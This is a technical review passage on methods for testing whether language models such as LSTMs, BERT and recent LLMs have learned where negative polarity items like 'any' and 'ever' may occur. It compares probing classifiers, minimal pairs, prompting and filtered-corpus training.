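| Held-out environment | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
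|---|---|---|
| "no" | 97% | 1 |
| "only" | 94% | 3 |
| adverbs | 93% | 2 |
| embedded questions | 93% | 6 |
| "not" | 91% | 2 |
| conditionals | 81% | 16 |
| simple questions | 80% | 8 |
| quantifiers | 78% | 5 |
| superlatives | 66% | 4 |

The classifier scored above 50% in every environment, so the hidden states must have something in common across environments. For "no", "not" and adverbs such as "rarely", this could be just that the words are negative. But "only" and "wonder whether" aren't negative in form, and the classifier did just as well on them. The result for conditionals varied greatly between LSTMs that differed only in their random starting point. Apparently, models with the same architecture and training text can either group "if" with the other licensors or keep it partly separate.

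It is less certain that the common element is downward entailment. In these sentences, the downward-entailing contexts are also the ones in which an NPI can come next, so the classifier may have found a signal for "any" rather than for entailment. Jumelet and colleagues repeated the test on LSTMs trained without NPIs to separate these possibilities. Another approach would be to run the classifier on contexts that have only one of the two properties, such as the restriction of "most".

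### Comparing the classifier with the output layer

A classifier can find a difference between hidden states that the model ignores when it predicts "any". Jumelet and colleagues devised a ranking method to check for this. The classifier has 650 weights, as many as the LSTM's output layer has for each word. If the model uses the difference the classifier found to predict NPIs, then the classifier's weights should resemble the output weights for "any" and "ever". They measured the resemblance with the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

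```
cos(c, w(v)) = c · w(v) / (|c| · |w(v)|)
```

Here |c| and |w(v)| are the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers calculated the cosine for all 50,000 words, ranked the words from highest to lowest cosine, and took the median rank of 11 NPIs: "any", "anybody", "anymore", "anyone", "anything", "anywhere", "dared", "ever", "nor", "whatsoever" and "yet".

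For the classifier trained on all nine environments, the median rank was 9. The best possible median is 6, since the 11 words can't all share first place, and chance would give about 25,000. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on each environment:

| Classifier trained on | Median rank of the NPIs |
|---|---|
| all environments | 9 |
| adverbs | 14 |
| "no" | 16 |
| "not" | 28 |
| embedded questions | 82 |
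| quantifiers | 206 |
| "only" | 449 |
| conditionals | 1,121 |
| superlatives | 1,248 |
| simple questions | 14,124 |

Jumelet and colleagues conclude from the first row that the model has aligned NPIs with a combination of the environments. A more mundane explanation is that a classifier trained on one environment can also use differences unrelated to NPIs. For example, "only" and "even" differ in many ways besides licensing. Training on nine environments at once favors the differences they share, including licensing.

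The same reasoning may explain the failure on simple questions. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the cause is the lack of a licensing word, since a question depends on the structure of the whole sentence. But "Did the boy" also ends in a noun and "The boy did" in an auxiliary verb, so a classifier can separate the contexts by the type of the last word. Its weights would then have little to do with "ever". Two other results suggest that the LSTMs had learned more about questions than the rank of 14,124 implies. The classifier trained on the other eight environments reached 80% on simple questions, and the LSTMs themselves usually gave the NPI a higher probability in the question.

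### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a high accuracy may reflect the classifier's own learning rather than what the hidden states contain. With enough training examples, a classifier could memorize which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 31. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a classifier can learn them only by memorizing each word. They define selectivity as:

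```
selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task
```

One study compared a linear classifier with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The study trained both to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo's first layer.

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
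| neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorize. This is another reason to prefer linear classifiers.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, hardly better than the untrained LSTM's 96.3%, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6. Individual words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a classifier that does well there must be relying on something more general than word identity.

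Jumelet and colleagues didn't use control tasks, though they suggest doing so in future work. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. For NPIs, a researcher could assign random labels to the words that distinguish the contexts, so that "rarely" and "even" could form one class and "sometimes" and "only" the other. If a linear classifier learned this arbitrary grouping nearly as well as the real one, the 97% from the random split would be no evidence of a category. Holding out an environment already serves much of the same purpose as a control task, because a classifier can't extend an arbitrary grouping to an environment it wasn't trained on.

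The scope task needs a different control, because words before the licensor tend to come early in the sentence and words after the scope tend to come late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by giving all hidden states at the same position one random label. In a second control, it shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. If the scope classifier did much better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, position alone couldn't explain its success.

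Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the whole approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. As long as no two sentences produce identical hidden states, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The information is therefore always there. They also see no reason to penalize a classifier for memorizing, and recommend using the most accurate one available. They suggest studying how easily a classifier can extract the information instead, though nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction.

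"Easily" does have a fairly clear meaning for the last layer of a language model, because information that a linear classifier can extract is in a form the output layer can use. The objection is stronger for earlier layers, which have no such natural standard.

### Information that is present but unused

A more serious objection is that a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models trained on natural language inference. They trained some of the models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. Classifiers could still predict tense from these models' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was hardly better for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, at 80% to 83%. Much of the information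 came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with.

Tracking negation helps a language model predict many things besides NPIs. For instance, "but stayed" is more likely to follow "He did not go" than "He did go". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the middle layers of multilingual models can tell negative from positive sentences with perfect accuracy. Classifiers trained in one language also work well in most of the other languages tested. Finding negation in a current model's hidden states is therefore unsurprising and reveals little about how the model handles "any".

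One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT's last layer still predicted the right word. The accuracies are so high because BERT's input in this experiment included the word itself.

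| Property | Accuracy of the classifier | BERT before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Classifiers could easily extract both part of speech and phrase starts, but only removing part of speech made BERT's predictions much worse. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties they studied, the classifier's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

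However, a model may still use information even if removing it does no damage. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) removed information about monotonicity (whether a context is upward- or downward-entailing) from models trained on inference. A classifier could extract monotonicity from one version of RoBERTa with 87.7% accuracy, but removing it changed the model's accuracy on inferences by only 0.09 points, even though the correct answers depended on it. Removing information about the answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, although the model must have been using that information. The procedure probably removes too little when a property has only two or three values, because the hidden state contains the same information in several forms. Whether a phrase starts at a word also has only two values, so the result for phrase starts may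 have the same weakness.

### What the ranking method adds

The ranking method shows more than a classifier's accuracy does because it uses the weights with which the LSTM computes its predictions. Moving a hidden state slightly in the direction of c changes the score of each word v in proportion to c · w(v). The NPIs rank near the top, so this move would raise their scores more than those of nearly any other word with output weights of similar length. Classifiers for most information that a model keeps for other purposes, such as tense, would be unlikely to have "any", "ever" and "anymore" among their closest words.

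The ranks don't show how close the match is, though. In 650 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. If all 50,000 words had random output weights, the highest cosine would still be only about 0.16. An NPI can therefore rank in the top ten even if most of what the classifier relies on is unrelated to that NPI. Publishing the cosines alongside the ranks would show how close the match is.

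Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the cosine depends on the coordinates in which the hidden states are written, whereas the output of a linear classifier need not. The cosine also treats all 650 numbers in a hidden state as equally important. If one of them hardly varies between sentences, a large weight on it in both vectors raises the cosine but has almost no effect on what either vector predicts. A researcher could avoid this problem by running real sentences through the model and measuring how strongly the classifier's score correlates with the model's score for "any".

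The ranking overlaps with the probability test too. In most pairs, the LSTMs gave the NPI a higher probability in the licensing context, so the output weights for NPIs must already separate the two contexts fairly well. A classifier trained to separate the same contexts is likely to end up with similar weights. The ranking also shows that the difference favors NPIs in particular, rather than raising the scores of hundreds of other words just as much. But this would be true even if the LSTMs had learned only where NPIs may occur and nothing about entailment.

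Finally, the method covers only the last step of the computation, so it can't show how the LSTM arrived at a hidden state that favors "any", or whether it used c-command. Researchers can investigate this by changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the predictions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses such interventions instead of classifiers to study NPIs. Tang removed a direction that distinguishes licensing contexts from others, and this weakened the effect of English negation on "any" in all 11 models that had passed the initial checks.

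## Why different tests of the same model disagree

Studies that reach different conclusions about NPIs usually differ in their models and sentences as well as their tests, so it's hard to tell what causes the disagreement. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt and colleagues avoid most of this problem by running five tests on the same model, BERT-large, using the template sentences described earlier.

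### Five tests of BERT

| Test | What the model has to do | Training for the test | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| acceptability classification | label one sentence as acceptable or not | BERT and an added classifier learn from labeled sentences | the label is right |
| absolute minimal pair | label both sentences in a pair | same classifier | both labels are right |
| gradient minimal pair | score both sentences in a pair | same classifier | the acceptable sentence scores higher |
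| cloze test | fill in the one word that differs | none | the acceptable sentence's word is more probable |
| feature probing | detect a licensor, an NPI, and whether the NPI is in scope | a small classifier learns from BERT's fixed hidden states | the feature label is right |

For the first three tests, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, that is, trained it further on labeled sentences. They trained some versions on 10,000 sentences about a single licensing environment, others on every environment except the one in the test, and another on CoLA, a collection of more than 10,000 example sentences from linguistics publications.

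The researchers scored classification and probing with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

```
MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

For classification, TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences the model labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable ones it rejects. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model's labels are unrelated to the correct ones.

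BERT scored 1.0 in every environment when it had trained on that environment. When it had trained only on the other eight, it still scored above 0.9 on conditionals and "not" but fell to 0.58 on simple questions. A model with that score could miss most of the unacceptable sentences. Three of the four sentences in each simple-question set are acceptable, so a model that accepted all of those and rejected only 40% of the unacceptable ones would score 0.58 and label 85% of the sentences correctly.

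The other tests gave mixed results. Gradient scores were nearly perfect in almost every environment. Absolute scores were nearly perfect for pairs that differ in the NPI, but lower for pairs that differ in the licensor or in scope. In the cloze test, accuracy was 76% to 93% for pairs that differ in the NPI. For pairs that differ in the licensor, accuracy was high for conditionals, "not" and "only", and low for quantifiers and superlatives. The probing classifiers detected licensors almost perfectly but were inconsistent on scope.

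Even the ranking of models depended on the test. A version of BERT with extra training on inference did worse than plain BERT at judging acceptability in most environments, but the two did about equally well in feature probing.

### Passing the gradient test and failing the absolute one

The table shows invented scores from two classifiers, each of which accepts a sentence if its score is above 0.5.

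| Sentence | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Has the guy worked with any teenagers? | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| \*The guy has worked with any teenagers. | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Both classifiers pass the gradient test on both pairs. Classifier A fails the absolute test on both pairs because its threshold is too low, so it accepts all four sentences. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make every label correct.

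Classifier B gets one pair right on the absolute test, but no threshold would get both pairs right, because it scores the bad sentence about the boys higher than the good question about the guy. Its scores also reflect something besides acceptability, such as how natural the rest of the sentence sounds. This influence cancels out when the two sentences in a pair are compared with each other, but not when sentences from different pairs are compared. Sentence probabilities behave the same way, since Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are strongly correlated.

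Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two scores that BERT's knowledge is systematic but not categorical. That description fits classifier B, but if BERT is more like classifier A, its knowledge may be fine and only the threshold may be wrong. To find out, a researcher could choose the threshold on a separate set of sentences and then repeat the absolute test.

The two scores also have different baselines. Random guessing would pass 50% of pairs on the gradient test but only 25% on the absolute one. People don't find the absolute test easy either. When rating these sentences, they accepted 87.5% of the acceptable conditionals and 37.5% of the unacceptable ones. If those judgments were independent, people would get both sentences right in only 55% of pairs.

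The gradient test has the opposite weakness, a ceiling effect. When almost every score is close to 100%, the test can't show that one environment is harder than another, although such differences appeared in both the cloze and absolute tests.

### What the classifier learns during the test

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the task. A perfect score after fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences from the same templates doesn't show that BERT had mastered that environment beforehand. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer minimal pairs, which don't require a trained classifier.

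BERT did better on the 104 handwritten sentences after training on CoLA than after training on the NPI templates, although it did better on most of the template sentences after the NPI training. One possible reason is that the classifier trained on the templates learned only that an NPI must come after its licensor. That rule works on the embedded-question templates but fails on some of the handwritten sentences.

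Results from a trained classifier can still be informative. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and it outperformed sentence probabilities on both minimal pairs and single sentences. Although the probe was trained only on English, it also outperformed probabilities in other languages. It couldn't have done that by memorizing English templates, so the hidden states probably contain some general information about grammaticality that sentence probabilities obscure.

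### What each test requires

Detecting a licensor takes very little knowledge of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues included a baseline that combines GloVe word vectors, ignoring word order, and it was nearly perfect at detecting licensors and NPIs. BERT's high scores on these two tasks therefore don't show that it has learned how licensors and NPIs interact.

The scope label may be unfairly hard. Every sentence gets one, including those with no NPI or licensor. In "Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery", the classifier has to detect that "often" is where an NPI would be within a licensor's scope, if the sentence had both. Encoding this is of little use to a language model. BERT could represent scope only where it matters and still do poorly on the label.

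The cloze test doesn't measure scope, because the sentences in each scope pair differ in where the NPI appears rather than in a single word. Word frequency also affects its results, since BERT can fail a licensor pair just because the licensor is rarer than its replacement.

Some disagreements may come from the sentences themselves. The probes performed poorly on superlatives, quantifiers and adverbs when the researchers left those environments out of fine-tuning. People also accepted the fewest of the supposedly acceptable sentences in these three environments (75%, 55% and 70%, respectively).

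### Asking the model directly

Newer models can answer questions about grammar. Researchers can give the model both sentences and ask which is better (a forced choice), or give it a single sentence and ask whether it is acceptable (a yes/no prompt). Outsiders can test many commercial models only this way, because the companies don't release the probabilities.

Hu and Levy (2023) warned against treating such answers as a substitute for probabilities. According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), they found that the two differ more when the prompt is less like predicting the next word.

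More recent results depend heavily on the model. *FreqBLiMP* compares three ways of scoring the same sentence pairs, with results averaged over all of BLiMP's constructions. The template method adds "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and measures the probability of the whole text.

| Model | Sentence probability | With template | Yes/no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
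| Gemma-4 E4B | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma has the worst sentence-probability score and the best yes/no score. It has learned to write replies to users, so the probability it assigns to an isolated sentence may depend more on how much the sentence resembles a typical reply than on whether it is grammatical. The small Gemma's sentence probabilities are as good as those of the larger base model, but its yes/no answers are barely better than guessing.

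### Why no single prompt is best

Ide and colleagues tested nine scoring methods and recommend yes/no prompts and templates over forced choice. They scored the yes/no prompt by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On BLiMP, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 77.1% by sentence probability, 81.9% by forced choice and 88.9% with the yes/no prompt. But for the base version of the model, the yes/no prompt had the lowest score of the three, at 73.6%.

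Whichever method was used, every model had trouble with pairs in which the unacceptable sentence contains the same words as the acceptable one in a different order. BLiMP's pairs that move "only" or "not" are of this kind, so they may be hard for reasons unrelated to NPIs.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that forced choice worked better than yes/no prompts, especially in larger models. The test was about which word to emphasize in an answer. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" isn't. Sentence probabilities worked better than forced choice for the smaller of the 17 models, but forced choice did much better for several larger ones and reached 95.3% for Gemma 4 31B.

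Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasis marks unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences noisy. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random punctuation. Forced choice lost less accuracy than sentence probabilities did, as the explanation predicts. Probabilities could also be noisy for NPI sentences made from templates, since many of them are sentences nobody would write.

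The two studies may disagree about forced choice because they ordered the sentences differently. Ide and colleagues put the sentences in random order and recorded which letter the model chose. Pasternak asked each question in both orders and added up the log probabilities of the correct letters, which cancels a general preference for "A" or "B". Prompt wording can matter too. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) found that one yes/no prompt made most models behave more like people than the alternatives did.

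### When the answer depends on position

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) measured how large this preference for a letter can be by giving 19 models 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs (none about NPIs), each in both orders. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs, and nearly always chose the same letter instead.

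The base version of Gemma-3 12B chose the same sentence in only 19% of pairs, yet its accuracy over the two orders was 84.6%. Babarytskyi and colleagues dismiss this accuracy as a product of the model's preference for one position, but that seems wrong. Let g be the model's preference for the acceptable sentence and b its preference for the letter A, both as differences in log probability:

```
acceptable sentence is A:   m₁ = g + b
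acceptable sentence is B:   m₂ = g − b
average:                    (m₁ + m₂) / 2 = g
```

The model chooses the same letter both times whenever b is larger than g in absolute value, but the average still gives g. A constant preference for a letter therefore can't produce 84.6% accuracy. The model must have preferred the acceptable sentence in most pairs, but too weakly to change its answer.

Someone who sees only the letters the model chose can't recover that preference. The model was right in both orders for 19% of pairs. For the rest, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, so counting letters would give an accuracy of only about 60%. This makes scores from closed models hard to interpret. GPT-4o's 52% on the pairs that move "only" could mean that it had no preference for either sentence, or that a preference for one letter hid a weak preference for the right sentence.

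### Two accurate tests that make different errors

Prompts and probabilities can both be accurate and still disagree about particular sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared them in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by probability, and larger ones did better when prompted. Agreement between the methods was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

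```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose both methods are right on 90% of pairs and their errors are unrelated. They would both be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, and most of each method's errors would be on pairs the other gets right.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers specifically reflect its own probabilities. If they did, the answers should match those probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. A model's answers therefore can't be used in place of its probabilities, even when both are usually correct.

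Pasternak suggests that measuring a model's probabilities tests something like production, while prompting it tests something like comprehension. On that view, neither test is the true measure of what a model knows. The analogy is reasonable but doesn't explain why the two tests disagree on a given pair.

### Tang's forced choice

Tang used both methods to test whether "only", "the first to" and "regret" favor English "any" more than Mandarin "shénme". In the forced choice, the models chose the more natural of two sentences, and Tang averaged the results over both orders of the sentences. The table shows how many models reliably showed the predicted English advantage. For each method, it includes only the models that passed that method's initial check.

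| Context | Sentence probabilities, 11 models | Forced choice, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| "only" | 5 | 8 |
| "the first to" | 7 | 7 |
| "regret" | 5 | 6 |

Seven of the eight models also showed the Mandarin advantage with "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently" in the forced choice. Most of these models therefore showed both halves of the contrast when prompted, although only 3 of 11 had done so in their sentence probabilities. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the models that failed the check for the forced choice, which could have been the weaker ones. The two measures still broadly agreed on which contexts favor an NPI, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.92.

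Tang concludes that the models have under-learned "any" in these English contexts, because its probability rises much less there than under negation. But when three language models rated the sentences, they gave those with "any" and "only" an average of 4.1 out of 5, nearly as high as those with "any" and negation.

Another explanation is that "any" is fully acceptable after "only" but less common there than after "not". Sentence probabilities would reflect that difference, while ratings and choices, which are based on how natural a sentence is, could be largely unaffected by it. If so, the models may have learned that "only" licenses "any", and the weak effect in their probabilities may accurately reflect how people write.

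### Explaining the rule first

*Explain-then-Process* shows how much a prompted score can change when the prompt explains the relevant grammar. On two difficult sets of NPI pairs from BLiMP, the researchers asked models to choose between A and B with or without a short explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations used in this table.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| question only | 73.3% | 75.7% |
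| question with step-by-step reasoning | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| explanation and step-by-step reasoning | 98.7% | 100.0% |

An explanation of an unrelated construction left GPT-4o at 74.3%, so the content of the explanation mattered. Without help, Sonnet wrongly preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to the version that begins with "Only a popsicle". It had paraphrased both sentences, and the researchers suspect that the paraphrases hid the difference in scope.

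The instructions for writing each explanation included sample pairs, so Sonnet may have worked out part of the rule from those. Still, it could state the rule well enough to raise its own score to 100%, so its original errors were probably failures to apply a rule it could describe.

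## Removing evidence from the training data

A model that makes "ever" more probable after "rarely" than after "sometimes" may have learned a general rule, or it may have learned only that "rarely" and "ever" go together. It would have had many chances to learn this pairing. According to counts in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, adverbs such as "hardly" license an NPI in 23 of every 100,000 sentences of the Wikipedia text on which Jumelet and colleagues trained their LSTMs. That is about 700 sentences, and the LSTMs were trained on each one 40 times.

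Filtered-corpus training can show whether a model would have passed without those 700 sentences, which minimal pairs, classifiers and prompts can't do because they test a finished model. Researchers remove a chosen kind of sentence from the training text, train a new model on what remains, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full text. If the new model still makes "ever" more probable after "rarely", it must have learned this from other sentences. Text that contains a construction is direct evidence for it, and text from which a learner has to infer it is indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes this distinction from research on how people learn language.

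### How researchers filter a corpus

1. Choose a construction, such as an NPI after an adverb like "rarely", and list the words that can appear in it.
2. Remove every matching sentence from the training text.
3. Make the full and filtered texts equally long, so that a drop in accuracy can't come from having less to learn from.
4. Train several models on each text, with the same architecture and settings.
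5. Test all the models on the removed construction and compare their accuracies.

Jumelet and colleagues filtered the training data using a list of 40 NPI expressions. Their filter removes a sentence if one of these expressions comes anywhere after a word that belongs to the chosen environment. It removes "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but keeps "Mary rarely ate cookies", so the model can still learn how people use "rarely". For simple questions, the filter removes any sentence that contains an NPI and ends in a question mark.

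Some studies control more carefully for corpus length. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* replaces each removed sentence with a neutral one of the same length. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which studies how models learn sentence structure in four languages, compares two versions of a corpus with the same number of tokens.

A filter can remove too much or too little. The one above would remove "If you did not call, press any key", although "any" is free-choice there. Such mistakes lose only a little training text. Leaving direct evidence in the data is worse, and this filter would keep "A doctor who knew anything about acupuncture was not available", because the NPI comes before "not".

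The list of NPIs also has gaps. It includes "in years" and "in decades" but not "in weeks", "in months" or "lift a finger", all of which are on the list of 160 NPIs in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*. Neither list has "either", as in "She does not drink milk either". The longer list comes with a filter that uses a parser to check that the licensor and the NPI are grammatically connected. In 200 hand-labeled sentences with several possible licensors, the filter picked the right one about 97% of the time.

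Researchers can estimate what a filter misses by reading a sample of the remaining text, as *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) does for question formation and reflexives. None of the NPI studies below reports such a check.

### Training without any NPIs

In their fourth experiment, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence that contained one of the 40 expressions, 75,062 of about 3.05 million sentences (2.5%). They trained five new LSTMs on the rest and repeated the classifier test. In the original LSTMs, the classifier might only have detected that an NPI could come next. The new LSTMs could not have learned that about any expression on the list.

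With a random split of the sentences, the classifier reached 95%, compared with 97% before. The table shows its accuracy on held-out environments:

| Held-out environment | LSTMs trained with NPIs | LSTMs trained without NPIs |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | 97% | 94% |
| "only" | 94% | 95% |
| adverbs | 93% | 88% |
| embedded questions | 93% | 89% |
| "not" | 91% | 86% |
| conditionals | 81% | 89% |
| simple questions | 80% | 78% |
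| quantifiers | 78% | 77% |
| superlatives | 66% | 57% |

Most results barely changed, so the LSTMs learned to represent most of these environments alike without seeing NPIs. Superlatives may be an exception. Jumelet and colleagues report no significant drops, but the score for superlatives fell to 57%, which is close to chance, and the 9-point drop is more than twice the standard deviation across models.

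The test sentences may make the held-out test easier than it looks. "Some" replaces "no" in one environment and "every" in another. A classifier trained on the "every" sentences can learn that "some" marks the wrong kind of context, then apply this to the "no" sentences without having learned any general category.

### Removing NPIs from one environment at a time

In the fifth experiment, Jumelet and colleagues tested the connection with NPIs directly. They made nine corpora, each without NPIs in one of the nine environments, and trained three LSTMs on each corpus. They then repeated the NPI probability test and the ranking method. In the ranking method, a low median rank means that a classifier's weights closely match the output weights for NPIs.

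The second column below shows how many of every 100,000 sentences contain an NPI in that environment, according to *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*.

| Environment | NPI sentences per 100,000 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Median rank before | Median rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditionals | 127 | 80% | 65% | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| "not" | 712 | 82% | 69% | 28 | 1,152 |
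| "only" | 85 | 84% | 74% | 449 | 1,418 |
| quantifiers | 179 | 79% | 69% | 206 | 1,509 |
| adverbs | 23 | 88% | 81% | 14 | 35 |
| "no" | 218 | 93% | 89% | 16 | 622 |
| simple questions | 10 | 72% | 68% | 14,124 | 28,670 |
| superlatives | 32 | 76% | 72% | 1,248 | 3,288 |
| embedded questions | 25 | 85% | 83% | 82 | 297 |

Every accuracy stayed well above 50%, so the LSTMs had learned something about each environment that didn't depend on finding NPIs in it. Jumelet and colleagues call the drops slight, which is fair for embedded questions but not for conditionals, where the LSTMs lost half their advantage over guessing.

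The drops tend to be larger in the more common environments, averaging 10 points in the five most common and about 4 in the four rarest. One likely reason is that the original LSTMs had little direct evidence about the rare environments, so they must already have relied on the others. The result for "not" also arose because "not" licenses about half of the NPI sentences in the table's second column, so removing them left the LSTMs with much less evidence about how to use "any" and "ever" in general.

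The median rank fell to chance (about 25,000) only for simple questions, but it was already poor, and accuracy fell by only 4 points. The filter had removed only about 300 sentences. The classifier's weights may also have little to do with NPIs, since the type of the last word is enough to separate these contexts.

### What the environments might have in common

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs use a general notion of monotonicity to decide where NPIs may occur. Their results rule out the simplest alternative, that the models had memorized pairs of licensors and NPIs. But the results don't show whether the LSTMs had learned anything about entailment, and some suggest that the property the models treat licensing environments as sharing is something else.

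Embedded questions lost only 2 points, the smallest drop of all, yet *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* points out that questions are not downward-entailing in any obvious way. Nonveridicality would explain the success with questions, but not the success with "only", which stayed at 74%.

The LSTMs may not have needed a single shared property. A model can get a held-out environment right just by treating it like one of the other eight. "Rarely" is used much like "not", and "whether" much like "if". Such similarities could link all nine environments even if no one property applied to all of them. Researchers could test this by removing the NPIs from a whole group of similar environments, such as all those with a negative word, and checking whether the models still generalize from questions and conditionals to "not".

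The accuracy test also has no control word. Almost any adverb is unusual after "The boy did", so "often", like "ever", might be more probable after "Did the boy". Scoring both words would show how much of the 68% accuracy on simple questions is specific to NPIs.

### How environments help one another

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* treats each environment as a separate task and tests whether learning one helps with the rest. The researchers trained LSTMs on the same Wikipedia text, saved them after every 100 batches and evaluated each saved version. Accuracy rose steeply during the first two passes through the text and then leveled off.

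They first counted how many examples of each environment an LSTM needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. It needed fewer for rarer environments, and the correlation between an environment's frequency and the number of examples needed was 0.89. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a model that learned all nine environments at the same moment would have processed far fewer examples of the rare ones by then, and the correlation would be perfect.

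The second experiment is better. The researchers made nine corpora, each of which kept NPIs in only one environment. For seven of the nine environments, LSTMs trained on the full text learned faster and ended up more accurate than LSTMs trained on that environment's corpus. Seeing NPIs in other environments tended to help more when the environment was rarer (r = 0.76).

It's less clear how much the model learned about one environment from the others. The corpus for simple questions has only about 300 NPI sentences, hardly enough to learn how "ever" is used. The researchers attribute the benefit to the variety of the examples rather than their number, but the full text also contains far more NPIs. A fairer comparison would train two models on the same number of NPI sentences, one with sentences from a single environment and the other with sentences from nine.

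### From LSTMs to transformers

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, extended the method to transformers and many other constructions. They wrote 15 filters, three of them for NPIs (after "only", with negation and in questions), and cut every corpus to 2.4 million sentences. They trained five LSTMs and five transformers on each filtered corpus and on the full one, for a total of 160 models. They tested these models, which had 67 to 68 million parameters, on BLiMP by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences.

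Accuracy on the constructions a filter had removed fell by an average of 5.4 points for LSTMs and 4.6 for transformers. The transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text, but this gave them no significant advantage here.

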